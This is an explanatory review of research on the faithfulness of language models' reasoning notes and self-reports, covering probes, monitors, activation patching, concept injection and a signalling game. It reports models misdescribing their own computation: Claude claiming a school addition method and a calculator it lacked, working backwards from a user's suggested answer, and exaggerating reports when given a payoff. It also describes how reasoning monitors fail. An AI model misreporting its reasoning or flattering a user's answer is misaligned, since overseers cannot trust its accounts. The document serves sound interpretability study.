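A probe this flexible might work out answers itself instead of reading them from the network. As a control, the researchers trained one on random labels, and it scored 28%, about chance. This is weak evidence against that possibility, because no probe could learn to answer new questions from random labels. The forced answers are better evidence, because the model itself gives them early. In DeepSeek-R1, the answer also became readable only from about layer 20, whereas a probe that could solve the questions itself might have succeeded at earlier layers.

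Boppana and colleagues call notes "performative" when the model is already confident but keeps writing as if it were still deciding. On a question about the term "New World Order", the probe gave one option a probability of over 90% before the notes began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times.

The word "performative" suggests pretence, which the experiment doesn't establish. DeepSeek-R1 had instructions to analyse each question step by step, and a person who is sure of an answer may also check the alternatives. The reader had instructions to treat discussion of the options as neutral and to hold back when in doubt, which would delay its predictions. The individual steps in the notes may all be correct, but the notes leave out how confident the model already was.

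On easy questions, most of the later steps made little difference to the answer. On MMLU, stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence kept 97% of the model's accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA, stopping at 80% confidence kept the same share of accuracy and saved half of the tokens.

The method needs a known label for every set of notes, which here is the option the model finally chose. A developer who wants a probe for a hidden reason has no such labels and would have to build examples where the reason is known by other means.

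### Changes of mind

The reader also marked places where the notes show backtracking, a sudden realisation or reconsideration of an earlier step. *Reasoning Theater* claims in its abstract that these occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows a large shift, but the figures in the paper show a weaker pattern.

The researchers classed a response as high-confidence if the probe stayed at 90% or more throughout. Of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU responses, 215 met this standard. These contained 0.020 changes of mind per step, against 0.045 in the others. Each of the three kinds was at least twice as common in the other responses. But the overall rate was 0.038 per step, which implies that about one in seven changes of mind came from a high-confidence response. GPT-OSS-120B showed a similar difference, with 0.053 per step in high-confidence responses and 0.096 in the rest.

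The comparison group also includes any response where the probe's reading stayed at, say, 80% throughout, so the figures link changes of mind to lower confidence more than to large shifts. To test for shifts directly, the researchers found places where the probability of the leading option changed by at least 20 percentage points between two steps. In DeepSeek-R1's notes on MMLU, reconsiderations were about twice as common in the ten steps after such a jump as elsewhere, but this was not the case on GPQA. The pattern also varied by model and with the researchers' choice of jump size and number of steps.

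In individual cases, the notes and the probe can match closely. One question asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe's confidence in the Python 2 answer rose to 90% before the model considered the difference between the versions in its notes, at step 38. The notes and the probe then switched to another answer at about the same time. The word "wait" in the notes gives a reader some reason to think the model was uncertain about the question, but it doesn't show that the model's estimate changed at that moment.

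### Probes that may only read the text back

Boppana and colleagues' probe predicted something that had not yet appeared in the notes. Probe results are harder to interpret when the text already contains what the probe is meant to detect, as the first case study by Li and colleagues shows.

The researchers had the language model DeepSeek-14B analyse 200 pieces of code for security flaws. Using fixed rules based on words and sentence structure, they separately labelled whether each analysis identified a vulnerability, whether it traced the flow of data, and whether it assessed if an attacker could exploit the flaw. They then fed the text back into the model, averaged its activations over up to 256 tokens, and trained a probe to predict each label from these averages. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98, where the score is the chance that a probe ranks a random text with the label above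 a random text without it. Guessing would score 0.5.

A classifier given only a list of the words in the same text did about as well as the probes. The probes' advantage over this classifier was no greater on the model's own text than on text by a larger model, DeepSeek-70B. The probes may therefore have recovered little more than the words the model had just processed. In 170 of the 200 cases, the text was the explanation that followed the notes, not the notes themselves.

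The researchers then intervened on the direction for identifying a vulnerability. They held the activations along it at their average value while the model read the prompt and wrote a new analysis. The verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases. Doing the same with each of five random directions changed it in 5 to 11 cases. In 13 of the 27 cases where the original analysis had identified a vulnerability, the new one no longer did. The *p*-values for these two results were 0.051 and 0.034, without correction for multiple tests. The software could extract both verdicts in only 36 of the 59 cases, so nobody knows whether the other 23 changed. This is modest evidence that the direction affects the analysis, but it does not show that the direction specifically controls the step of identifying a vulnerability.

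The panel mentioned earlier, made up of three OpenAI models, had to grade the analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect.

| Model that wrote the analysis | Analyses | Panel agreed with human label | Always "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-14B | 59 | 42% | 53% |
| QwQ-32B | 54 | 56% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 58 | 55% | 62% |

The panel labelled only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. One that it failed to label incorrect was about a program that set aside 2*n* + 1 bytes for two copies of a string of length *n*. The model wrote that a null character inside the string would make the program underestimate the space it needed. This was wrong because the functions that measure and copy the string all stop at the same null character, so the copies fit.

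A second human expert with the same materials as the panel agreed moderately with the original labels, at 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The panel's agreement with either person was only about 0.15. The task was therefore hard but feasible, and the panel's low agreement was at least partly due to the panel itself.

The panel would probably be more accurate on ordinary cases, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose a sample with many monitor errors. A second panel, with models from three companies, beat the baseline (71% to 53% for DeepSeek-14B) when it only had to separate correct analyses from all others. That test was exploratory, and one of the three models gave usable votes on only 15 of the 59 analyses. The study is good evidence that a reader can fail for reasons unrelated to unfaithful notes, but weaker evidence that these particular notes were faithful.

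### An effect that is easy to detect and hard to locate

The second case study by Li and colleagues has the opposite result. They gave DeepSeek-14B four versions of 398 questions from MMLU and GPQA, for a total of 1,592 prompts. In one version, a Stanford professor endorsed a wrong option. The model chose that option in 112 cases, including 48 where it had answered correctly without the endorsement.

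To find where the professor's influence acted, the researchers used activation patching. They copied activations from the run without the professor into the run with the professor and measured how far this moved the model back towards the right answer. If *m* is the model's score for the right option minus its score for the professor's option, the share restored is

*R* = (*m* patched − *m* with professor) / (*m* without professor − *m* with professor).

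For example, if *m* is 4 without the professor, −2 with the professor and 1 after patching, *R* is 3/6, or one half. If a site carries the professor's influence, patching it should produce a higher *R* in cases where the answer changed than in control cases where it did not.

Only one of seven tests found such a difference. That test scanned six layers and the last 24 token positions in 33 changed cases and 33 controls. The researchers had picked the most promising sites from those same cases, and the difference disappeared when they tested sites on cases they hadn't used to choose them. The measure also has faults, because the denominator of *R* varies between cases and the researchers cut off values outside the range from 0 to 1.

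GPT-5.4 correctly classified all 22 cases (95% confidence interval 85–100%) in a balanced sample, where guessing would give 50%. As noted earlier, this monitor did no better than a rule that looked only at the answer.

The notes mentioned the professor in 73% of the selected cases. Across 30 cases, mentions had almost no correlation with how much patching restored (0.006). In the nine changed cases, the correlation was 0.58, but nine cases are too few to rule out chance. So even when notes mention an influence and a reader can detect its effect, the notes may not describe how the influence worked.

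### One way to add and another way to explain it

Lindsey and colleagues had more success in tracing causes, on examples they chose for the purpose. They built an approximate copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku that replaced many of its internal units with 30 million "features". Each feature is a signal that is active for only some inputs, and many respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. For a given prompt, the researchers traced which features influenced one another and the answer, then suppressed some of those features in the original model to check the influences they had traced.

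When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it follows two routes at the same time. The first estimates the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The second finds the exact last digit, with features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 leading to a lookup feature, which indicates that the sum ends in 5. The network then combines the results to get 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

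When asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in school, saying it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The researchers traced the answer in that conversation and found the same features as before. The model correctly described combining 6 and 9, but the traced routes do not follow the school procedure of carrying and adding the tens.

The likely reason is that the two skills come from different parts of training. The model learned to explain addition from texts where people explain it, but learned to add through whatever adjustments improved its predictions. Both methods give 95, so checking the answer would never reveal that the explanation was wrong.

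The researchers also tested the lookup feature in a very different setting, an academic citation where the model had to predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The same feature for 6 and 9 helped the model reach 1995. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is strong evidence that the feature's label is accurate.

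### Working backwards from a suggested answer

The same study compared written reasoning on problems of different difficulty. To find the square root of 0.64, Claude 3.5 Haiku took the square root of 64 internally, as its notes implied. For the cosine of 23,423, which it could not work out directly, it wrote that it was using a calculator, though it had none. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation, though their method could have missed one, and concluded that the model was probably guessing.

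In a third version, the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model had to compute a cosine and multiply it by 5. The traced features showed the network dividing the suggested 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which the model then wrote as the value of the cosine. The true value is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians. The notes showed a cosine followed by a multiplication, although the network had started from the user's answer.

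Suppressing the features for 4, 5 and dividing by 5 made the model less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggestion, the model's working changed to reach the new suggestion. The answer to the square root problem stayed correct whatever the user suggested.

Changing the suggestion would have been enough to show that the working depends on it. Measurements inside the network also show how. In this case, the model performs a division that the notes present in reverse.

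These examples show that such things happen but don't show how often. The researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then explained only a small part of the computation. Their method doesn't trace what makes the model attend to one part of a prompt over another, so it can't explain why the model attended to the user's answer. The researchers also started with a clear idea of what they might find, which a developer looking for an unknown motive would not have.

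### Which internal contents a model can put into words

Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its addition suggests that some computations are less available for report than others. Gurnee and colleagues examined this difference in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), mostly using Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each token in the model's vocabulary, they estimated the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to write that token now or later. The estimate uses

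*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer, position *t*′) / ∂*h*(this layer, position *t*), for *t*′ ≥ *t*.

The fraction measures how a small change in the activations *h* at one layer affects the final layer at the same or later positions. Averaging it over 1,000 texts shows what a signal generally makes the model more likely to write, rather than its effect in one text. Multiplying an activation by *J* and applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words.

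When the model had to think of a sport, "Soccer" appeared high on this list before the model answered. Replacing the "Soccer" direction with the "Rugby" direction made it answer "Rugby". The researchers then split the model's internal representations of various concepts into a part they could build from a few of these word directions and a remainder. The word part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. Swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely replies in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder at the same strength.

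The method selects directions for their effect on what the model writes, which partly guarantees this result. The method's results on unspoken reasoning are more informative. To complete "the number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify a spider without naming it. Swapping the unspoken "spider" for "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. In 90 questions of this kind, swapping the word part of the unspoken step gave the answer for the new concept 61% of the time. Swapping the rest of the step did so 28% of the time, which fell to 6% when the researchers also stopped the change from spreading to the word part.

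Another experiment shows that a concept can be readable from a model's activations even when the model doesn't use it for the task. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the internal direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then labeled the passage as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had been readable from the activations in every version of the task. The pattern was similar across eight passages.

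The content may also become readable only when a question requires it. In 11 passages with lines of a fixed width, the model broke its own lines at about the right place, although no line length was readable in the word directions. When the model was asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in those directions, and changing them changed its reply. So a model's report can depend on a different internal representation from the one that guides its ordinary behaviour, even when both concern the same fact.

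This may help explain the mistaken account of addition. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 and the answer 49 each became the top-ranked reading, in that order. A model might therefore be able to report its intermediate results more accurately than the procedure that produced them, but neither study tested this.

According to Anthropic, a model that cannot use these word-related representations still converses normally and recalls simple facts, but loses its more complex reasoning abilities. The word directions are an incomplete guide to those representations because they cover only concepts that fit into a single token and are hard to interpret in roughly the first third of the network. In a broader test, where the same concept swap had to work for several different questions, the expected answer came first in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101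 when the swap was applied at double strength. Swaps of number words were especially unreliable.

Outside researchers also cannot inspect Claude's activations. Hugging Face's *J-Space* works through a small example of the method on an open model, which makes the technique easier to check but doesn't test the results for Claude. A developer with access can use a list of concepts such as "spider" or "French" to see what a model can probably report. The list doesn't fully explain an action, and the developer still has to change the activations to find out whether a listed concept affected it.

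## Tests of whether models can report their own internal states

Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its addition was wrong, but even a correct account would not have shown that the model had examined its own internal states. Suppose a model tells a user that it is less reliable with long multiplications than with short ones, and tests confirm this. The model may have some access to its own computation, but anyone who had read the prompt and knew a little about language models could have given the same answer.

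Introspection means reporting an internal state by accessing that state. An accurate report is not enough to establish introspection, because a model can use general knowledge to report correctly on a typical system. The difference matters most when a system is unusual, and developers mostly want to learn about a system that has picked up a flaw others lack.

### People misstate their reasons too

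The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed the evidence on whether people can report their own mental processes in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one. No shopper gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson also found that outsiders who only read about a situation tended to name the same causes as people who had been in it. They concluded that people often infer their reasons from common beliefs about causes and mistake the result for direct knowledge of their own minds.

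Researchers test a language model's self-reports by comparing them with another model's descriptions of it. If the other model has the same information and describes the first model as well as the first describes itself, the self-report is not evidence of inside access. If the first model describes itself better, researchers call that advantage privileged access.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

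In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They asked a model, M1, to predict properties of its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as whether its reply to a question would begin with a vowel. They also trained a second model, M2, on records of M1's behaviour and asked it to predict the same properties of M1's behaviour. If M1 still predicts itself better than M2 does, it is probably using information that M2 lacks.

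M1 predicted its own behavior better than M2 did, but only after training for the task. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) also note in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, as Binder and colleagues had, that M1 may simply run the hypothetical question through its own network and read off the answer it would have started to write. That would give M1 an advantage over M2 without requiring it to represent anything about its own processing. Such forecasts are still useful when a developer cannot stage the situation, though asking the real question is a better test when that is possible.

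The definition in MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* also gives both models equal resources for training and answering, and gives M2 access to M1's inputs and outputs, so that the comparison is fair to M2. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process available to an outsider that uses the same amount of computation or less.

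Researchers have tested whether models can report their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. Models could appear to meet a loose definition of introspection while failing a stricter one. For example, a model that has just written erratic text can guess that its temperature is high, but so can anyone else who reads the text.

### Describing a tendency learned in training

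In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to show a tendency, such as making risky choices, without describing it to them. According to *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026), the models could describe the tendency when asked. They could not have got this description from the question or from general knowledge about language models, since neither includes what their latest training had changed.

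A simpler possible explanation is that training on risky choices shifts everything the model writes about choices, including its description of itself, even if nothing in the network represents the tendency as the model's own. Morris and Plunkett call this problem causal bypassing, in which an intervention produces an accurate report without acting through the state the report describes. Bozoukov and colleagues found that a single vector added to the activations could capture the effect, which would fit this explanation.

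Plunkett and colleagues made guessing harder by training models to give randomly chosen weights to the features of a classification problem. A model might learn to give price three times the weight of distance. The models reported these weights accurately, although common sense could not have told them which weights had been chosen at random. Plunkett and colleagues note that the models may have been recalling stored facts about themselves rather than observing a decision as they made it.

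A model's stored fact about itself can be as informative to a developer as its observation of itself, as long as the fact stays true. Later training could change the model's description of itself without changing its behaviour, for example if graders reward it for calling itself cautious.

### Planting a thought and asking about it

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided training and changed the activations directly. To get a vector *v* for "bread", he recorded a Claude model's activations after the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added this vector at one layer while the model read a question and wrote its reply:

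*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Here *h* stands for the normal activations and *α* for the strength of the injection. The model was told in the prompt that a researcher could inject thoughts, and was asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

Lindsey counted a reply as a success if it was coherent, reported an injection, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. He added the last condition because injecting "bread" makes a model likely to write that word, and the model could then infer the injection by reading its own reply. In one failed trial, the model first denied an injection, then wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, where it made no sense, and only then changed its answer.

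Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time with 50 random concepts, injected at the best strength and in the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. The released Claude models never reported an injection in 100 trials without one, which is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

At these rates, a positive report is much more informative than a denial. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular internal state is present, and treats every unsuccessful reply as a denial. Even with a false-alarm rate of 3%, a successful report raises that estimate to 87%, but a denial lowers it only to 45%.

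To test whether the vectors made the model more likely to say yes in general, Lindsey injected them while asking unrelated questions whose answer was obviously no. The model did not say yes more often. The model might also have claimed a detection in order to bring up the injected concept, so he changed the prompt to let it talk about any concept if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected 18% of 50 injections. But when he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injections, two of 50 replies suggested introspection.

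In another experiment, closer to the questions users ask, Lindsey put the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's side of a conversation, where it made no sense, and asked the model about it. The model called the word an accident. When he also injected "bread" into the model's activations from before that word, the model accepted it as intentional.

The model's account of its earlier intention therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, not only on the visible text. In the train example, a model asked why it changed 45 to 35 might also be able to draw on its earlier activations, as long as the software had kept its notes. Such an account can still be wrong, as it was when the model claimed an intention that Lindsey had planted.

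### Noticing an injection and naming it

Two groups repeated the injection experiment with models whose activations anyone can inspect. Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, in almost 88,000 trials. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies Gemma3-27B. Lindsey co-wrote that paper, so it is less independent than the other study.

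| Model | Reports an injection | Also names the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, best setting | – | about 20% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B, best layer for each | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, best layer for each | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma3-27B, moderate strength | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma3-27B, refusal removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma3-27B before assistant training | about 40% | – | 42.3% |

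The rows can't be ranked against each other, because the experiments used different layers, injection strengths and judges. Lederman and Mahowald also excluded incoherent replies from their rates, and strong injections produced many such replies.

Lederman and Mahowald base their main argument on the gap between the first two columns of figures. When Qwen reported an injection but named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases. Llama's most common wrong answer was also "apple", at 21%. The other wrong answers tended to be common, concrete and pleasant, and had no evident connection to the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald infer that these models detect that something is unusual, but not what it is. On this view, a model sometimes names the right concept because the injection makes it more likely to write that word.

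Further experiments support the separation between detecting an injection and naming the injected concept. When Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's earlier "Ok" in the prompt with the concept, such as "Bread", this helped Qwen and Llama name the concept more than it helped them detect the injection. Qwen's wrong guesses typically came about 12 words into its reply, whereas the right ones came after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. When the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began to reply, Qwen detected injections nearly as often but mentioned the right concept much less often.

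That last result holds only for injections in the middle and later layers. In the earlier layers, where detection was most frequent, stopping the injection did not significantly change how often Qwen mentioned the concept, so some information about the content must have survived. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this information can affect the model's words without the model recognising it as an injected thought.

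Their controls also show that an injection can easily produce false reports. At one setting where Qwen often detected injections, it claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of replies, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported actual injections more often than it made either false claim at that setting, but at many other layers it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. A developer who relied on one layer and one question could easily mistake this effect for introspection.

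Lederman and Mahowald compare their result to Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people correctly sense that something has happened but then make up a story about what it was. The comparison suggests that a model's report that something is off is more trustworthy than the explanation that follows it.

### How the network detects an injection

Macar and colleagues traced part of the mechanism in Gemma. Some internal features, which they call gates, push the model towards answering "No" when asked about an injection. A large number of other features respond weakly to different kinds of disturbance, and together they suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "Yes". When the researchers reset the main gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' suppressed activity into runs without an injection, the model reported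 an injection in up to 25% of cases.

A general tendency to say yes is a poor explanation for this evidence. If detection depended on a single "yes" direction, an injection and its exact opposite could not both trigger it, but both did in 23% of cases for pairs of concepts that Gemma detected easily. Naming the injected concept relied on largely different mechanisms in later layers, as Lederman and Mahowald's results would suggest.

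Macar and colleagues tested successive versions of an open model, OLMo-3.1-32B, and found that it learned to tell whether an injection was present from training on pairs of better and worse replies. After the earlier training on sample replies, it reported an injection *less* often when there was one than when there was none. After the training on pairs, its detection rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by about 10 percentage points. The change did not depend on any single subject in the training data, and the contrast between better and worse replies seems to have mattered most.

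Removing the direction in Gemma's activations that leads it to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. If a developer starts with a 50% estimate that there is something to detect, a denial from the modified model lowers it to 28%, compared with 47% for the original. A positive report from the modified model raises the estimate to 90%, while one from the original raises it close to certainty.

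### Tampering or just an odd situation?

In the original experiment, the model was either in a normal state or under an injection. A model that could tell only whether its situation was unusual would therefore do as well as one that could detect tampering with its activations. To separate these two abilities, Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept and related everything to it.

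Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B could both tell ordinary trials from injections, with few false alarms. They also frequently classed the obsessive prompts as injections, which is partly understandable because the only other option was to report no intervention. But when given a separate option for manipulation of the prompt, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". Gemma-3-27B also failed to tell injections from obsessive prompts.

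Singh and colleagues could not test Claude, because outsiders cannot alter its activations, so their result may not hold for the models Lindsey tested. They also don't claim that the open models lack introspection. Introspection in the strong sense that interests them requires a network to represent something about its own representations, and correct answers alone cannot show whether it does. A program that measured the size of its activations and printed "my activations were altered" above some threshold would also detect many injections. They regard the work by Macar and colleagues as a first step towards finding evidence of introspection inside the network.

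The mechanism in Gemma seems to fit either interpretation, because it combines many weak signs of disturbance into one answer. Researchers could learn more by checking whether an odd prompt suppresses the same gates as an injection.

The false-alarm rate is the more practical problem, since a developer might accept the threshold program if its alarms were reliable. The zeros in the table come from ordinary prompts, and the obsessive prompts show that the rate can be far higher on strange ones. A deployed system reads plenty of strange text without being told which unusual internal states to ignore.

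### Tests that an outsider can pass

Singh and colleagues also re-examined two experiments in which researchers had derived labels from a model's activations and asked the model to predict them. Because the labels described internal states, correct predictions looked like evidence that the model could access those states.

Ji-An and colleagues had a model read short accounts of people's actions, such as telling a crying baby that they loved or hated her. A classifier sorted the texts into two groups based on the model's activations, and the model had to learn from labeled examples which group each text belonged to. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the network's initial representations of the words, before any layer had processed them. When the labels were based on the main pattern of variation in the activations, these classifiers predicted them as well as the model did,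 or better.

The other labels came from a classifier trained to recognise ethical violations. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training, the classifier still defined a direction in the activations, but the direction no longer matched anything obvious in the text. The model's accuracy dropped almost to that of always guessing the more common label.

The second experiment, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, used prompts that contradicted what the model had learned in training, such as a statement that the capital of France is Rome. The model had to predict, on a three-level scale, how strongly its network favoured each of the conflicting answers. Classifiers given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", did at least as well as the model.

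| Label to predict | Model's accuracy | Classifier that saw two names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-70B, strength of known fact | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3-70B, strength of prompt's claim | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3-27B, strength of known fact | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3-27B, strength of prompt's claim | 42% | 50% |

The classifiers had no sign that the prompt contained a false claim. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers relied on something as simple as how common each name is. The comparison removes the reason for thinking that the models needed access to their own states, although it does not prove that they used the same shortcut.

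### Signals that lie close to the surface

An injection might also be unusually easy to report because it leaves an unusually obvious trace. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) measured how obvious that trace is. They gave OLMo 3 nine numbered sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly," and disturbed the activations for one of them. They then asked the model which sentence they had altered, which avoids the bias towards "yes". On the same trials, they trained a linear probe to identify the altered sentence from the activations at the point where the model would answer. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

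| Stage of OLMo 3 32B | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens of training | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released model, before assistant training | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The disturbance was four times as large as the typical activation and came at the first layer. When the researchers put it at layer 6 of the released model, accuracy fell to 37.7%. A single score is therefore weak evidence of what a model can or cannot locate. The probe also had 288 labelled examples to learn from, while the model had none. The researchers chose the main setting after looking at a range of results.

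A probe could find the altered sentence even in untrained networks with random weights. When the disturbance was very strong, the probe was right 31.5% of the time just after the list of sentences and 21.5% of the time after another 256 tokens of text. The architecture alone therefore carries a trace of the disturbance forward. A trained model that reports the location has learned to use a signal that exists even without training, which is a real but narrow ability.

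The reasons that interest developers may leave much fainter traces than a large artificial disturbance does. Li and colleagues, for example, found no compact place in the network where the professor's endorsement acted. A model that can locate a large artificial disturbance may therefore not be able to report an influence like the endorsement.

### Reports of experience and feelings

Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes added to its reports that an injected thought felt like an intrusion or stood out unnaturally. Lindsey had chosen the injected concept, so he could check whether the model named it correctly, but not how the thought felt or whether it felt like anything. He warns that such details may be made up.

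Training makes these reports even harder to interpret. A model trained to deny having feelings will deny them whether or not it has any, and a model that has learned from human writing to talk as if it has feelings may claim them either way. Researchers know when they have planted a cue, but they have no cases where they know whether a model has feelings, so they cannot measure how informative these reports are.

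*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) measured how often models deny having preferences or experiences, using 4,595 conversations with 115 models, about 40 per model. In each conversation, the model was first asked what creative writing prompt it would choose purely for its own enjoyment. It then responded to that prompt, described what its thinking had been like, and rated that thinking on 16 scales, such as cool to warm. Another language model judged whether the replies contained these denials, and people checked a sample.

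Models denied having preferences in 11.4% of opening replies and denied having experience in 18.0% of final replies. Most models rarely did either, but a few did so nearly every time.

| Model | Denial in first reply | Denial in final reply |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 85% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.5% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 family | 82–95% | 82–95% |

Meta's Llama models were close to zero on both. Such large differences between companies suggest that training shapes the answers, although the study did not examine or vary training. The differences are also a good reason not to treat one model's denial, or another's claim to enjoy poetry, as a finding about its internal states.

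The study's stronger claims go beyond this evidence. DeTure argues that the denials misrepresent the models' states, because a model may deny having preferences and then write about the room it occupies when nobody is prompting it. But the conversation required the model to write about something, and its choice of topic doesn't establish a preference in the sense it had denied. Models that denied preferences also chose consciousness-related themes less often than the others, at 31% compared with 53%. The final survey cited research on introspection, which may have encouraged some answers over others. DeTure acknowledges that "the question is genuinely uncertain" can be labeled as a denial and that the study has no ground truth. Claude, from one of the model families tested, helped write the paper.

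DeTure also warns that a model trained to misreport its feelings may become less honest about its intentions and abilities, but did not test this and proposes it for future work. Macar and colleagues provide some relevant evidence from a setting where the truth is known. When they trained models to affirm having thoughts and internal states, the models detected injections considerably more often. Teaching a model to deny all inner states may therefore also suppress some accurate reports about them. The experiment checked only reports of injections, so it doesn't show that the models' claims to have feelings are accurate.

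In 2023, Perez and Long proposed training models to answer questions about themselves that outsiders can check, in the hope that accurate reporting would carry over to questions outsiders cannot check, such as those about experience. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, has since trained models on checkable questions about their internal workings. Some networks contain many parallel parts, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. One question was which expert a given layer ranked highest for a particular word. The text does not contain the answer, but the developer can look it up. In a model with 256 experts per layer, a random guess would be right less than 0.4% of the time.

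Geiping reports that models can learn to answer such questions, as well as questions about how uncertain they were about the next token, without losing their other abilities. Training keeps changing the network's internal states, so the right answers have to come from its current version. A model trained on outdated answers could at best learn to guess from the text.

He also points out that developers can check the answers to nearly all the training questions in Perez and Long's proposal, but not the answers to the questions it is ultimately meant to address. A developer could hold back some checkable questions from training and test whether the model reports honestly on those too. The developer would still have to assume that this honesty extends to questions such as whether the model is suffering.

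## Experiments in which the system gains from a particular report

In the injection experiments, nothing in the prompt gave the model a reason to prefer one answer over another. Developers also need reports in situations where the system's score or success at its assigned goal depends on what the reader believes. A prompt can create this situation for one conversation, for example by telling a sales assistant to maximise purchases. Training can also reward some reports more than others, which changes the network itself and so affects conversations where nobody mentions a reward.

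In the experiments so far, stating a payoff in the prompt led models to exaggerate, but an informed reader could correct for this. Penalising the notes during training did more damage because it removed the information.

### A payoff stated in the prompt

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, had language models play the sender in the Crawford-Sobel game. Each round gave the model a value of *t* between 0 and 1, the gap *b* and the payoff rule, and asked for a single message without explanation. In the earlier example, *t* is the share of a coding agent's changes that work, and *b* is how much more the agent would like the developer to ship. The gap was 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12. A third of the main prompts were neutral, a third told the model to maximise its own payoff, and a third told it that accurate and honest communication was important.

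The study began with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers later added four reasoning models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. Including the follow-up experiments, they collected 39,569 messages. The averages below leave out Llama, which broke the required format 16.4% of the time.

The receiver was a statistical reader rather than a person or a model. The researchers fitted it to the relationship between a model's messages and *t*, then used it to estimate *t* from messages left out of the fitting. They scored the messages by mutual information, scaled so that 1 means the message identifies *t* to within a twentieth of the range and 0 means it gives no information about *t*.

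| Gap *b* | Most informative equilibrium | Models' messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| 0.01 | 0.529 | 0.960 |
| 0.04 | 0.327 | 0.907 |
| 0.08 | 0.221 | 0.852 |
| 0.12 | 0.183 | 0.815 |

The messages became less informative as the gap widened, as the theory predicts, but at a gap of 0.12 they still scored 4.5 times as high as the best equilibrium. Cai and Wang found in 2006 that human senders also tend to reveal more than the theory predicts. The new study had no human participants, so it can't show whether models reveal more than people do.

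The models reported the single number *t* + *b*, whereas the theory predicts messages that name an interval. With a gap of 0.12, an agent whose changes work 62% of the time would write "0.74". At a gap of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of *t* + *b*, and with no gap the models reported *t* exactly. This resembles the constant exaggeration in Kartik's model of senders who dislike lying.

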